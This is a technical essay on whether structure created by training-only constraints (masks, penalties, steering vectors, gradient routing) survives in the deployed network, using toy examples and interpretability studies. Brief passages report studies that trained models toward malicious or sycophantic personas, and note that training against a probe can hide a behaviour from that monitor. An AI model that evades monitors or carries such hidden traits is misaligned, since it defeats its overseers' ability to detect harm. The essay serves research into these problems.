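# Whether structure created by training-only constraints survives in the deployed network

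## How a network in training differs from the network that is used

Developers use training-only constraints to shape a neural network while it learns, and remove them before anyone uses the network. For example, a developer may add a penalty to the quantity that training minimizes, or put an extra instruction in front of every training example. Often the aim is better accuracy. In other cases the developer wants a network whose inner workings people can follow, or one that does not pick up a harmful trait, and then somebody will want to rely on the structure that the constraint produced. The constrained network is the network as it runs in training, with the constraint active, and the deployed network is the one that people use. An analysis of the constrained network holds for the deployed network only if the two compute in the same way.

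### Parameters, the forward pass and gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable values, called parameters. Most of them are weights, which set how strongly the output of one unit (a "neuron") counts in the input of another. To use the network, a computer turns the input into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights and applies a simple nonlinear rule. The last layer produces the output, such as a probability for every possible next word. One such run is called a forward pass, and the intermediate values are called activations.

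Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running list of activations for each token, called the residual stream. Attention heads bring in information from other tokens, while blocks of neurons called multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, transform the information at a single token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying networks' internals, describes the residual stream at any layer as the sum of the original input and everything the heads and MLPs have added up to that point. A researcher can therefore remove or swap one contribution and see how the rest of the network changes.

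Training needs a loss, a number that measures how bad the network's outputs are. For networks that choose among classes, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, describe the normal objective as maximizing the average log probability of the correct answer, and the loss is that average with a minus sign. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step downhill and repeats this many times:

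θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss and η for the step size.

Software computes the gradient automatically. PyTorch, a widely used library for building networks, records each operation during the forward pass and then works backward through the record using the chain rule of calculus. Its documentation, *Autograd mechanics*, summarizes this as "what you run is what you differentiate". So if the forward pass in training contains a mask or random noise, gradient descent adjusts the parameters to work well with the mask or noise in place. The update rule has no term for how well the same parameters would work without it.

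### What deployment takes away

Hinton and colleagues compare training and deployment to the stages of an insect's life, in which the larva feeds and the adult travels and reproduces. Training has to extract structure from very large, repetitive datasets, but it can be slow. A network that serves many users has to answer quickly and with little computation. Engineers therefore have ordinary reasons to run a network differently in the two stages. PyTorch provides a switch between training and evaluation modes that changes how some modules behave without changing the parameters.

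Training-only constraints differ in what disappears at deployment:

- A loss term or a gradient rule. The developer changes what training minimizes, or how gradients reach the parameters, and the forward pass stays as it was. An example is a penalty that grows with the number of tokens each attention head draws on, which makes attention patterns easier to read.
- A mask, an added vector or a prompt. This sits inside the forward pass, so the computation itself changes when it goes. In *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), the training runs add a fixed vector standing for an unwanted trait to a language model's activations during fine-tuning (further training on a narrower dataset).
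- Noise. Dropout sets randomly chosen neurons to zero in training and leaves all of them on in use.
- Batch statistics. Batch normalization rescales activations by the mean and variance of the group of examples that the network is processing in training, and by stored averages in use.
- Numerical precision. Quantization rounds the weights to fewer digits for deployment.
- The network itself. In distillation a second network, the student, learns to imitate the outputs of the trained one and takes its place.

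The list is ordered roughly from the smallest departure to the largest, judged by the kind of change rather than its measured size. Light rounding, for example, may well change a network's outputs less than removing a prompt does.

When the constraint is a loss term, the difference between the network in training and the deployed network seems simple at first. Training minimizes L_task + λR, where L_task is the ordinary loss, R is the penalty and λ is its weight. R affects which parameters training reaches, but it is not part of the network's computation, so removing it after training leaves the network unchanged.

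The main experiment in *Shifting the Gradient* trains Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 28 transformer blocks, while adding a vector, multiplied by 2, to the output of the twentieth block. The original weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only a set of small add-on matrices. These matrices therefore adapt to a network whose later layers always receive the vector, although those layers never receive it when the model is used.

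The last three kinds are constraints only in a loose sense. Engineers don't train in high precision to give a network a particular structure, and batch statistics are mostly a by-product of a method for stabilizing training. These kinds belong here because each creates a train-inference mismatch, a difference between what a network computes in training and what it computes in use, and because engineers have measured such mismatches for much longer than anyone has studied constraints meant for interpretability or safety.

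A mismatch can also appear unintentionally. In reinforcement learning for language models, where the model improves by trying out answers and receiving scores, one program usually generates the answers and another computes the gradients. Both load the same parameters, but *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that they assign different probabilities to the same token because they round numbers differently and add them in a different order. The average difference is small, but *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that it can reach 1.0 for a few extreme tokens, which means that one program treats a token as certain while the other gives it almost no chance. As a result, the parameters that are best for the program that trains the network may not be best for the program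 that runs it, which *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) calls the deployment gap.

### Why developers drop the constraint

Some constraints must be removed after training because they make no sense in use. A single user's question does not come with a batch of other examples to average over, and leaving dropout on would make the answers vary randomly. A training prompt may even ask for behaviour that the developer wants to avoid, so it can't be left in place. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), one set of models learned from insecure computer code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The models behaved normally without that instruction, but a similar one, such as "You are evil", easily brought the bad behaviour back.

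Speed is another reason. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) explains that programs that serve language models often store intermediate results in fewer digits or calculate in low precision, which saves memory traffic and arithmetic.

The third reason is lost capability, which matters most for constraints meant for interpretability. The clearest figures come from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), in which OpenAI researchers trained small transformers on Python code and forced most weights to be zero. After each training step they kept only the largest entries of every weight matrix, gradually keeping fewer until about one weight in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is enough to produce a given behaviour. The benefit of sparsity was that circuits were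 about sixteen times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss.

But sparser weights also meant a worse loss at a given model size. Larger models eased the trade-off, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. They describe such models as extremely inefficient to train and deploy, and unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a later model pair, which joins a sparse core to an ordinary dense output stage, recovers more of the lost capability than models that are sparse throughout. Gao and colleagues kept the zeros in place after training, so theirs is not a training-only constraint, but their results show the drawbacks that a developer would hope to avoid by imposing a constraint in training and lifting it afterwards.

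### Why this matters to someone who relies on an analysis

A good analysis of a network predicts what it will do on inputs nobody has tried. Gao and colleagues traced what determines whether one of their models closes a list with one bracket or two. The model averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, and the number of brackets depends on whether that average is high enough. They predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model fail, and it did. If the model had used this method only while a constraint was active, and the deployed version used a different one, the deployed version might still close every list in the test set correctly. But the analysis would give no basis for predicting that it fails on long lists.

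Ordinary capability tests can't be relied on to detect the lasting effects of a constraint applied only during training. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) compares ordinary fine-tuned models with models that had a trait vector added only during training. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the coherence of the answers stayed essentially the same, but refusals changed. When the vector represented hallucination (making things up), the success rate of attacks in HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, fell by 39 to 85 percentage points on all three models, far more than hallucination itself fell. When it represented sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the shifts were small and their direction varied with the model and the benchmark. The large change happened to make the models more cautious, but a developer who looked only at capability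 scores would have missed it. The experiment measured only behaviour, and a change in internal computation that doesn't affect behaviour on the test inputs is even harder to notice.

### The instruments for looking inside

Researchers have to examine the network's computation to find such changes. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) orders their questions from weakest to strongest: whether a network encodes a property, whether a component causes a behaviour, and what algorithm leads from the input to the output. Knowing whether a network encodes a property does not settle the other two questions.

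A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in the space of its activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) discusses the classic example, in which lists of numbers stand for words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a list close to the one for "queen".

Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions. Elhage and colleagues gave a tiny network five features to store in two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as directions arranged in a pentagon. These directions overlap, so an active feature makes its neighbours appear slightly active too, which is called interference. Superposition is one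 likely reason a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and forcing weights to zero is one way researchers try to discourage it.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network meant to undo superposition after the main network has been trained. It approximates an activation vector h as Dz, where D is a large dictionary of directions and z is a list of their strengths, nearly all of them zero. The usual version minimizes ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, which balances accurate reconstruction against the total strength of the directions used. Researchers fit an SAE to the activations of one network, so if they fit it to the constrained network, they have to check that its dictionary still describes the deployed one.

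A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations, such as whether a word is a noun. High accuracy shows that the property can be read from the activations. As Barez and colleagues stress, it does not show that the network uses that information, because activations can carry information left over from earlier steps that no later layer reads.

Researchers have to intervene on a network to establish causes. A convenient example is the quote-closing circuit of Gao and colleagues, which ends a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron in the first MLP detects an opening quote, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit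 has 12 nodes (single neurons or channels) and 9 edges (single nonzero weights).

Ablation means removing a component or replacing its output to see whether behaviour depends on it. Gao and colleagues froze components at their average activation. Across their tasks, freezing everything outside a circuit left performance intact, so the circuit was sufficient. Freezing only the circuit badly damaged performance, so it was also necessary.

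In an interchange intervention, a researcher replaces an activation with its value on another input and checks whether the output changes as predicted. In the quote example, the researcher would run the network on a string that opens with a single quote, insert the quote-type value from a string that opens with a double quote, and see whether the network closes with a double quote. This test is more specific than ablation because it checks for a particular new output rather than any damage to the output.

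Few circuits are as tidy as this one. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit usually explains 60–80% of a behaviour's variation, and that redundant pathways can keep a behaviour going after an ablation. The typical account of how a network does something is therefore incomplete even before anyone lifts a constraint.

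## What it means for a structure to survive

The constrained network is f(x; θ, c), where x is the input, θ is the set of parameters, and c is the mask, vector or prompt that the constraint adds to the forward pass. The deployed network is f(x; θ), which drops c. A penalty adds no c, so the two networks are the same function. Quantization and distillation also replace θ with new parameters θ′, so the deployed network is f(x; θ′).

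The claim that a structure "survives" the removal of c can mean several things, and good evidence for one may be poor evidence for another. A two-weight network is enough to show most of the differences.

### A toy network with a mask and a penalty

The network has one input, one output and two parallel connections:

y = (w₁ + w₂)x

The target is y = x, so any two weights that add up to 1 solve the task. Suppose the developer wants the output to depend only on the first connection, and the weights start at w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.3.

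One option is to mask the second connection during training. The constrained network is then (w₁ + m·w₂)x with m = 0, and the loss is half the mean squared error, where E stands for the average over the training inputs:

L = ½ E[(w₁ + m·w₂ − 1)² x²]

The gradient has two entries:

∂L/∂w₁ = (w₁ + m·w₂ − 1) E[x²]

∂L/∂w₂ = m (w₁ + m·w₂ − 1) E[x²]

With m = 0, the slope for w₂ is always zero, so gradient descent leaves w₂ at its initial 0.3. It raises w₁ to 1, which brings the loss to zero. When the developer removes the mask, the network outputs 1.3x, which is 30% too large on every input. The training record would not have shown this problem, because the network made no errors with the mask on.

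The other option is to keep both connections open and add a penalty, (λ/2)w₂², to the loss. The slope for w₂ becomes (w₁ + w₂ − 1)E[x²] + λw₂. Both slopes are zero only when w₁ + w₂ = 1 and w₂ = 0, so training ends with w₁ at 1 and w₂ at 0. Dropping the penalty then changes nothing. (The penalty gets w₂ all the way to zero only because w₁ can do the whole job. If the task needed both connections, training would settle on a compromise.)

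For comparison, without any constraint, the two weights have the same slope and rise by the same amount, to 0.4 and 0.6. If the developer lifts the mask and keeps training, both weights fall by 0.15, to 0.85 and 0.15.

| Training | w₁ | w₂ | Deployed output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask on w₂, then lifted | 1 | 0.3 | 1.3x |
| Mask lifted, then more training | 0.85 | 0.15 | x |
| Penalty on w₂ | 1 | 0 | x |
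| No constraint | 0.4 | 0.6 | x |

### Four meanings of survival

- Agreement: the deployed network gives the same outputs as the constrained one.
- Presence: a researcher can find the intended structure in the deployed network's weights or activations.
- Use: the deployed network relies on the structure, so ablating it changes the output.
- Exclusivity: the structure is the only route to the behaviour.

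For most purposes, a structure survives if it is present in the deployed network and the network uses it on the inputs it actually receives. A stronger requirement is exclusivity, which means that no other structure produces the same behaviour. Catching every instance of a harmful behaviour by monitoring one circuit requires exclusivity, but learning how a network usually closes a quotation doesn't.

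Each of these can hold without the next. The network that kept training after the mask was removed has agreement without presence. It gives the same output as the masked network on every input, but it no longer has the single-connection structure, since w₂ now carries 15% of the output. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) describes a less artificial case. In a modular network, the first output depends on only one input, y₁ = f₁(x₁). A non-modular network computes y₁ = f₁(x₁) + g₁(x₂, x₃, x₄) and reaches the same performance because training has brought g₁ to zero on the training data, although the unwanted connections are still in the weights.

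A network can encode a quantity without using it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that adds three digits, i, j and k. Its three hidden units hold i + j, i + j + k and k, and their output weights are 0, 1 and 0. A researcher who suspects that the network first adds i and j, and then adds k, will find both i + j and k perfectly encoded. But the whole output comes from the middle unit, so ablating the other two has no effect.

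Something similar happens in a real language model, although less cleanly. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a linear probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model, instructed to answer wrongly, answered "True" or "False" to factual statements. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features, then ranked the features by their weight in the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 2 of the top 16 features appeared on both lists, and only 22 of the top 200. Ablating 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and ablating 54 flipped 27%. Ablating features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random ones flipped 1%. The gap between the shared and probe-only features was smaller (12% against 8.5%) when Tiwari and colleagues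 chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other. The probe-only features therefore do affect the model's answers, but less than their weight in the probe suggests.

In most cases, the network probably uses a structure without relying on it alone. In the retrained toy network, ablating w₁ reduces the output from x to 0.15x, so the network uses that connection, but it also has another. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses an example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it first, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise. Language models similarly contain "backup" attention heads that take over when a researcher ablates the heads that normally do the job.

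The four meanings aren't strictly ordered, however. The unmasked network that outputs 1.3x has lost agreement, but w₁ is still 1 and contributes most of the output. A deployed network can therefore give different answers from the constrained one and still retain much of the intended structure.

### Why equal accuracy is weak evidence

Developers usually check agreement roughly, by comparing accuracy on a benchmark, but two networks can have the same accuracy and get different questions right. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared language models before and after compression. They counted "flips", meaning answers that went from right to wrong or wrong to right. Across six ways of rounding the numbers in a model, accuracy changed by at most 2 percentage points, but flips reached 13.6%.

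The gains and losses cancel even though most answers were right to begin with and there are more ways to be wrong. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin between a model's top two options. Compression acts like a small amount of noise, which changes answers where the margin was narrow. Margins are narrower when the model is wrong, so a larger share of the wrong answers changes. On a question with four options, at least about a third of those changed answers become right.

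Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, found the same pattern in public evaluation records. Of 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original, 145 showed exactly equal accuracy, but in 128 of these the two models differed on which questions they got right. In a separate experiment, two compressed versions of one model scored within 0.58 points of each other on 1,000 mathematics problems, yet 17.66% of the problems were solved by only one of them. That was the most extreme of eight cases, but the share of answers that changed between right and wrong was typically about 13 times the difference in accuracy. Singh studied compression rather than masks or penalties, but gains and losses can cancel out regardless of what made two networks differ, so there is little reason to expect accuracy to be more informative for other methods.

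Comparing outputs question by question solves this problem, but different algorithms can still give the same outputs. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count. For each procedure, they generated 100 transformers that carry it out, and all 600 were at least 96% accurate. A high score on this task is therefore almost no help in telling whether a network sorts or counts.

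In the extreme case, behavioural tests can't distinguish one structure from another. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) compares a small network whose units feed back into one another with a chain that has no feedback. The two give the same response to every input at the delay when an experimenter reads the output, so no number of such trials can distinguish them. Recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 for the right answer after about 17 trials. But in related networks with several unrecorded units, even recordings of any length leave part of the organization undetermined.

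### The argument from constraint to deployed network

A developer who trains a network under a constraint C and later relies on the resulting structure is making an argument, usually implicitly. I reconstruct it in four premises.

Premise 1: Training under C produced the intended structure in the constrained network.

Premise 2: The network that researchers analysed computes in the same way as the deployed network.

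Premise 3: The deployed network uses the structure to produce its outputs.

Premise 4: This remains true on the inputs that the network meets in deployment, and after any further training.

Conclusion: The deployed network computes in the way that the developer wanted C to bring about.

A network can do everything the developer measures without having the structure, which is a problem for premise 1. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tiny network that computes logical AND. Two inputs, each 0 or 1, feed two hidden units, h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂, and the network answers "true" when h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. It is right on all four possible inputs, but each hidden unit mixes x₁ and x₂, whereas the intended program keeps x₁ in the first unit and x₂ in the second before combining them.

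An interchange intervention shows that the network doesn't quite do this. If we copy h₁ from the run on (1, 0), where it is 0.45, into the run on (0, 1), where h₂ is 0.5, the program would hold two ones and answer "true", but the sum is 0.95 and the network answers "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 81.25%. One training step on a failed swap raised it to 100%.

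Even 100% does not establish premise 1. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, trained transformers on such swaps until every part assigned to the intended program responded correctly. Parts with no assigned role still affected the output, because the training had never intervened on them. (A strict version of the method, which also penalizes these outside effects, largely removed the problem.)

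It is also hard to decide what counts as "the" structure of a network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to try every circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average. Finding the intended circuit among these would be weak support for premise 1, because a search would also find many others. Méloux and colleagues note that a pragmatist may not mind, so long as the explanation predicts what the network does and how to change it. They also found fewer interpretations when a network had to learn several tasks at once, so the toy result may overstate the problem for larger models, although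 nobody has shown that the problem disappears.

Premise 2 is trivially true for a penalty, provided that researchers analyse the final parameters. For a mask, the toy network is a counterexample. The training loss did not depend on w₂, so the size of the error depends on the value w₂ happened to start with. If w₂ had started at 3 instead of 0.3, the deployed network would have output 4x. Large networks may well tolerate the removal of a constraint better than a network with two weights, but this has to be tested for each kind of constraint, because training under C does not guarantee it.

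One objection to premise 3 is that a structure can be present without being used. Another is that even a successful ablation may show little about the structure it targets. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five language models. When they built the circuits from whole attention heads and MLP blocks, ablating a task's own circuit usually damaged performance badly. But ablating another task's circuit did nearly as much damage, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points of accuracy under one method of finding circuits and 5.4 under another. Every task needed much of what the ablations removed. Circuits made of individual neurons were far more specific, with differences of 29.4 and 26.8 points, but few of their neurons recurred from one example of a task to the next.

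No finite set of tests can establish Premise 4. In the non-modular network described above, for example, the unwanted term g₁ is zero only on the training data. When the researchers added noise to the activations at test time, the networks trained with the modularity penalty had a lower test loss than those trained with an ordinary penalty on weight size, once there was enough training data. Similarly, Gupta and colleagues concede that their strict method keeps the parts outside the circuit from varying the output on the task's own inputs, but not necessarily on others. Further training can also undo the structure. In the toy network, further training after the mask was removed restored the correct output by dividing the work between the two connections, which the developer had wanted to prevent.

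### Which comparisons test survival

The most direct test is to apply the same instrument to both forms of the network, with c present and with c removed. In the toy network, the first connection carries all of the output when the mask is present and 1/1.3, or about 77%, in the deployed form. For a larger network, the instrument might be a probe, a sparse autoencoder or a set of interchange interventions, and the researcher should first apply it unchanged. Fitting a new probe to the deployed network instead tests whether the information is still there in some form, and Barez and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible probe can score well by exploiting noise. If the old instrument fails, the structure may have vanished, or it may only have moved to a different direction in the activations.

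Sun and Toneva compare two networks without first describing the algorithm of either. They make variants of each network by altering components that don't affect its behaviour, and check whether the network's internal activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. If they don't, the two networks probably share an algorithm. On the list task, the score averaged 0.43 between different sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The method seems well suited to comparing constrained and deployed networks, but they tested it only on networks built or trained separately.

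A researcher can test whether the deployed network uses a structure by ablating it in that network. Ablating it in the constrained network isn't enough, because lifting a mask may open a second route that makes the first one dispensable. The damage also has to be compared with a baseline, since removing any large group of components tends to hurt performance. Li and Subramani therefore compare ablating each circuit with ablating a random set of components of the same size and mix of types, and with ablating the circuits of other tasks. To test exclusivity, the researcher has to intervene on everything outside the structure, which should leave the output unchanged if the network relies on that structure alone.

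A negative result from an ablation is harder to interpret. Self-repair, in which later components make up for an ablated one, can hide the fact that a network was using a structure. Redundancy can hide it too, because when two components are each sufficient, removing either one changes nothing. Mueller recommends ablating components in combination, and activating a component when it would normally be silent to see whether the behaviour appears. Mueller also notes that researchers have not yet demonstrated fully redundant simultaneous causes in large language models, where components more often add to one another's effects. The result of an ablation can also depend on the replacement value. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations in their networks with their averages, only the intended circuit had an effect, but when they used zeros, other parts appeared to matter.

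Finally, a control trained without the constraint shows whether the constraint produced the structure. In the toy network, the control sends 60% of the output through w₂, so the penalty made a difference. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) made a similar comparison for a connection-cost penalty and found that networks trained without it had modules that were significantly less isolated than those in any network trained with it. If the control had shown the same modules, finding them in the deployed network would not be evidence that an effect of the penalty had survived.

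One control run is not enough, because training runs differ by chance. Singh found that drawing a different sample of calibration text, which the compression methods use to choose their rounding, reversed the ranking of two methods in five of eight comparisons. A researcher who compares one constrained network with one control could easily mistake such variation for an effect of the constraint.

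## Constraints that act only through the loss or the gradient

A penalty or a gradient rule leaves nothing to restore before deployment, whereas circuit condensation cuts connections during training and restores them in the deployed network. For penalties and gradient rules, the open question is therefore whether training produced the intended structure at all.

The one exception is that developers often use a gradient rule to confine an unwanted capability to one region of the network and then delete that region, which changes the computation.

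### Meeting a penalty without serving its purpose

Suppose one path through a network computes v·w·x, where w and v are successive weights, and the developer tries to weaken the path by penalizing w². If w starts at 0.3 and v at 1, training can shrink w to 0.01 and raise v to 30. The penalty falls from 0.09 to 0.0001, but the product v·w is still 0.3, so the path contributes as much as before.

Penalizing both weights closes this loophole. For a fixed product, v² + w² is smallest when the two weights are equal in size, where it equals twice the product, here 0.6. The penalty then can't fall further unless the path gets weaker. But in a large network, later layers can scale a signal back up in many places, so a developer should measure the path's effect on the output instead of relying on the penalty. Training against an activation probe carries a similar risk, since it can lower the probe's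 reading without removing the behaviour the probe was meant to detect.

Concept bottleneck models have a subtler version of the problem. Such a model first predicts a set of human-chosen concepts, then computes its answer from those predictions alone. For example, a model that identifies birds might predict "red breast" and "long beak" before it names the species. During training, an extra loss compares each predicted concept with a human label.

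The predictions are usually probabilities, and a probability can carry more information than the concept it stands for. Suppose the model gives "red breast" a probability of 0.02 for grey birds photographed over water and 0.08 for grey birds photographed in woodland. Both values correctly mean "no", and the concept loss is low for both. But a later layer can amplify the difference and use the background to guess the species, an effect called concept leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated it with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). The only concepts were whether a digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, and the task was to tell odd from even among the other digits. Both concepts are false for all of these digits, so they should be useless, yet the model did better than chance.

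*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) proposed passing on only yes-or-no concept values and adding a separate channel for useful information that the concepts leave out. This keeps that information out of the concept values, but the answer then no longer depends on the concepts alone.

### Training a network to follow a causal model

Interchange intervention training, the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, puts the test for a structure into the loss. A researcher would normally swap activations to examine a finished network. Here the swaps are training examples:

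1. The developer writes a causal model C, a small program that solves the task by the intended steps.
2. The developer aligns each intermediate variable V of the program with a part of the network, Π(V), such as a group of neurons.
3. For a pair of inputs, the base b and the source s, the computer runs the program on s and records the value of V. It then runs the program on b with V set to that value. The result is the counterfactual label, meaning the answer that the program would give if V had been different.
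4. The computer makes the corresponding swap in the network, copying the activations of Π(V) from the run on s into the run on b.
5. The loss measures how far the network's output is from the counterfactual label, and gradient descent reduces it.

If Int(M, b, s, V) stands for the output of M on b after V has been copied from s, the loss is

L = Σ Loss( Int(C, b, s, V), Int(N, b, s, Π(V)) )

where N is the network and the sum runs over pairs of inputs. The gradient flows back through both of the network's runs, so layers before the swap learn from the source as well as from the base. Developers add the ordinary task loss on runs without swaps, which is how the deployed network will run.

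In one of Geiger and colleagues' tasks, each image contains four handwritten digits. The top-left digit is a pointer to the answer, with 0 to 3 selecting the top-right digit, 4 to 6 the bottom-left, and 7 to 9 the bottom-right. The causal model reads all four digits and then follows the pointer. If the pointer in the base image is 5 and the bottom-left digit in the source image is 8, copying the activations assigned to the bottom-left digit from source to base should make the network answer 8. On this task and two language tasks, the method generalized better than data augmentation and multi-task training, and it matched the causal model better under swaps.

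The small AND network described earlier shows what a single update does. The update raises the main weight into the first unit from 0.45 to 0.5012 and the main weight into the second from 0.5 to 0.5512. It also lowers the threshold from 1 to 0.9488 and raises the output weights slightly above 1. The swap that had failed with a sum of 0.95 now gives

1.0231 × 0.5012 + 1.0256 × 0.5512 ≈ 1.08

and the network correctly answers "true". But the two cross-connections still have a weight of 0.05, so the first unit still responds a little to the second input, which the intended program would not allow. Interchange intervention accuracy counts only final answers, and this much mixing is too small to change one.

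Geiger and colleagues prove that if the loss is zero, the program is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that matching swaps have the same effect on the answer in both. The reverse isn't true. The updated AND network's loss is still above zero, but the network satisfies the definition because the definition allows the leftover mixing.

Later work describes the limits of such tests more generally. According to *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026), swaps establish a weaker relation than arbitrary interventions, because they cover only internal states that the network's own runs produce. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) objects that the accuracy score compares outputs and ignores the causal model's variables and mechanisms. A high score is therefore good evidence that the aligned parts have the right effects on the tested inputs, but much about the rest of the network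 remains unknown.

### Computation outside the assigned parts

Gupta and colleagues found a gap in the parts that training never swaps, and this gap matters more than a little leftover mixing. In their example, a three-node network should compute 3x + 2, and only one node belongs to the intended circuit.

For example, suppose the assigned node outputs 3x + 2 and the other two output x and −x, which cancel on ordinary inputs. If we swap the assigned node, the output is 3s + 2 + b − b = 3s + 2, as the causal model requires, so the network passes every swap included in training. If only the assigned node mattered, swapping the node that outputs x would leave the output at 3b + 2. Instead, the output becomes 3b + 2 + s − b, which is wrong whenever s and b differ.

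The strict version of the method adds a loss for swaps of unassigned parts, U:

L_strict = Σ Loss( y_b, Int(N, b, s, U) )

Here y_b is the correct answer for the base input, so the loss is lowest when the swap makes no difference. With squared error, the strict loss in the example above is (s − b)² for each pair, which is zero across all pairs only if the extra node has the same value on every input.

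Gupta and colleagues used Tracr, which compiles small programs directly into transformer weights, to get networks whose correct circuits they already knew. They trained new transformers to implement 16 of these circuits, assigning each part of a circuit to a randomly chosen attention head, or to the MLP, in the same layer. Training continued until every swap of an assigned part gave the right output on the validation data and every swap of an unassigned part left the output unchanged. For comparison, they trained another set without the strict loss.

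Both sets scored 100% on swaps of assigned parts, so only swaps outside the circuit could tell them apart. Gupta and colleagues have since published 86 strict models as InterpBench, a benchmark for methods that search for circuits. The models are very small and each performs one task, so they don't show how hard it would be to enforce a circuit in a large language model.

The strict loss gives no guarantee beyond the task's own inputs. Suppose x lies between 0 and 10 in training and an extra node outputs max(0, x − 10). The node is always zero in training, so the strict loss is zero too. At x = 12, the node adds 2, and the network outputs 40 instead of 38. An unassigned part may also contribute a nonzero constant, which probably helps explain why such parts appeared to matter when Gupta and colleagues ablated them with zeros.

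Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, ran into much the same problem with a penalty on positions in activation space. They trained small autoencoders (networks that compress an input and then rebuild it) on colours. The compressed code ẑ is a unit vector, and a penalty of 1 − ẑ·v pulls examples labelled "red" towards a chosen direction v. About 83 labelled examples out of 96,064 were enough to align red with v.

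Zeroing the weights for that direction removed red, as intended, and raised its squared error by 0.33, but it also raised the error for cyan by 0.34. The penalty fixed the position of red without keeping other colours off the same axis. Cyan is the complement of red, so it had probably settled at the opposite end. In a second design, Fraser and Wielopolski added a fifth dimension and two penalties that push all examples away from the red direction, while the labelled reds are still pulled towards it. Deleting the direction then raised the error by 0.34 for red and not at all for cyan. They chose each model from 60 training runs, favouring the most selective, so a typical run may separate the colours less cleanly.

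### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, control which parts of a network learn from which examples. They multiply gradients by a mask that depends on the training example. In ordinary backpropagation, the slope of the loss at a node v is a sum over the nodes u that v feeds into. Gradient routing gives each term a weight α, which the developer can set differently for each example:

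g(v) = Σᵤ α(v,u) · g(u) · ∂u/∂v

Training is normal when every α is 1. If α is 0 on a connection, no gradient passes back along it for that example, but the forward pass stays the same. In code, the developer replaces an activation a with m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a), where stop(a) equals a but blocks its gradient. The two terms add up to a, while the gradient is m times its usual size.

Cloud and colleagues trained an autoencoder that turns pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. They let the digits 0 to 4 train only the top 16 numbers and the digits 5 to 9 only the bottom 16, and added a penalty that favours small values. Then they trained a separate decoder on the bottom 16 numbers alone. It could rebuild 5 to 9, but it produced almost the same picture for every digit from 0 to 4. This is good evidence that the split formed, because an autoencoder does not separate digits by default.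 Even one trained on only half of the digits encodes the others well enough to rebuild them.

Labels can affect more than the examples they are attached to. In a 303-million-parameter language model, Cloud and colleagues sent the gradients for the token "California" to a single entry of the residual stream in the middle layers. After training, that entry was also associated with Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento, although the researchers had never routed those words. Adding one number to the entry made the model write about California.

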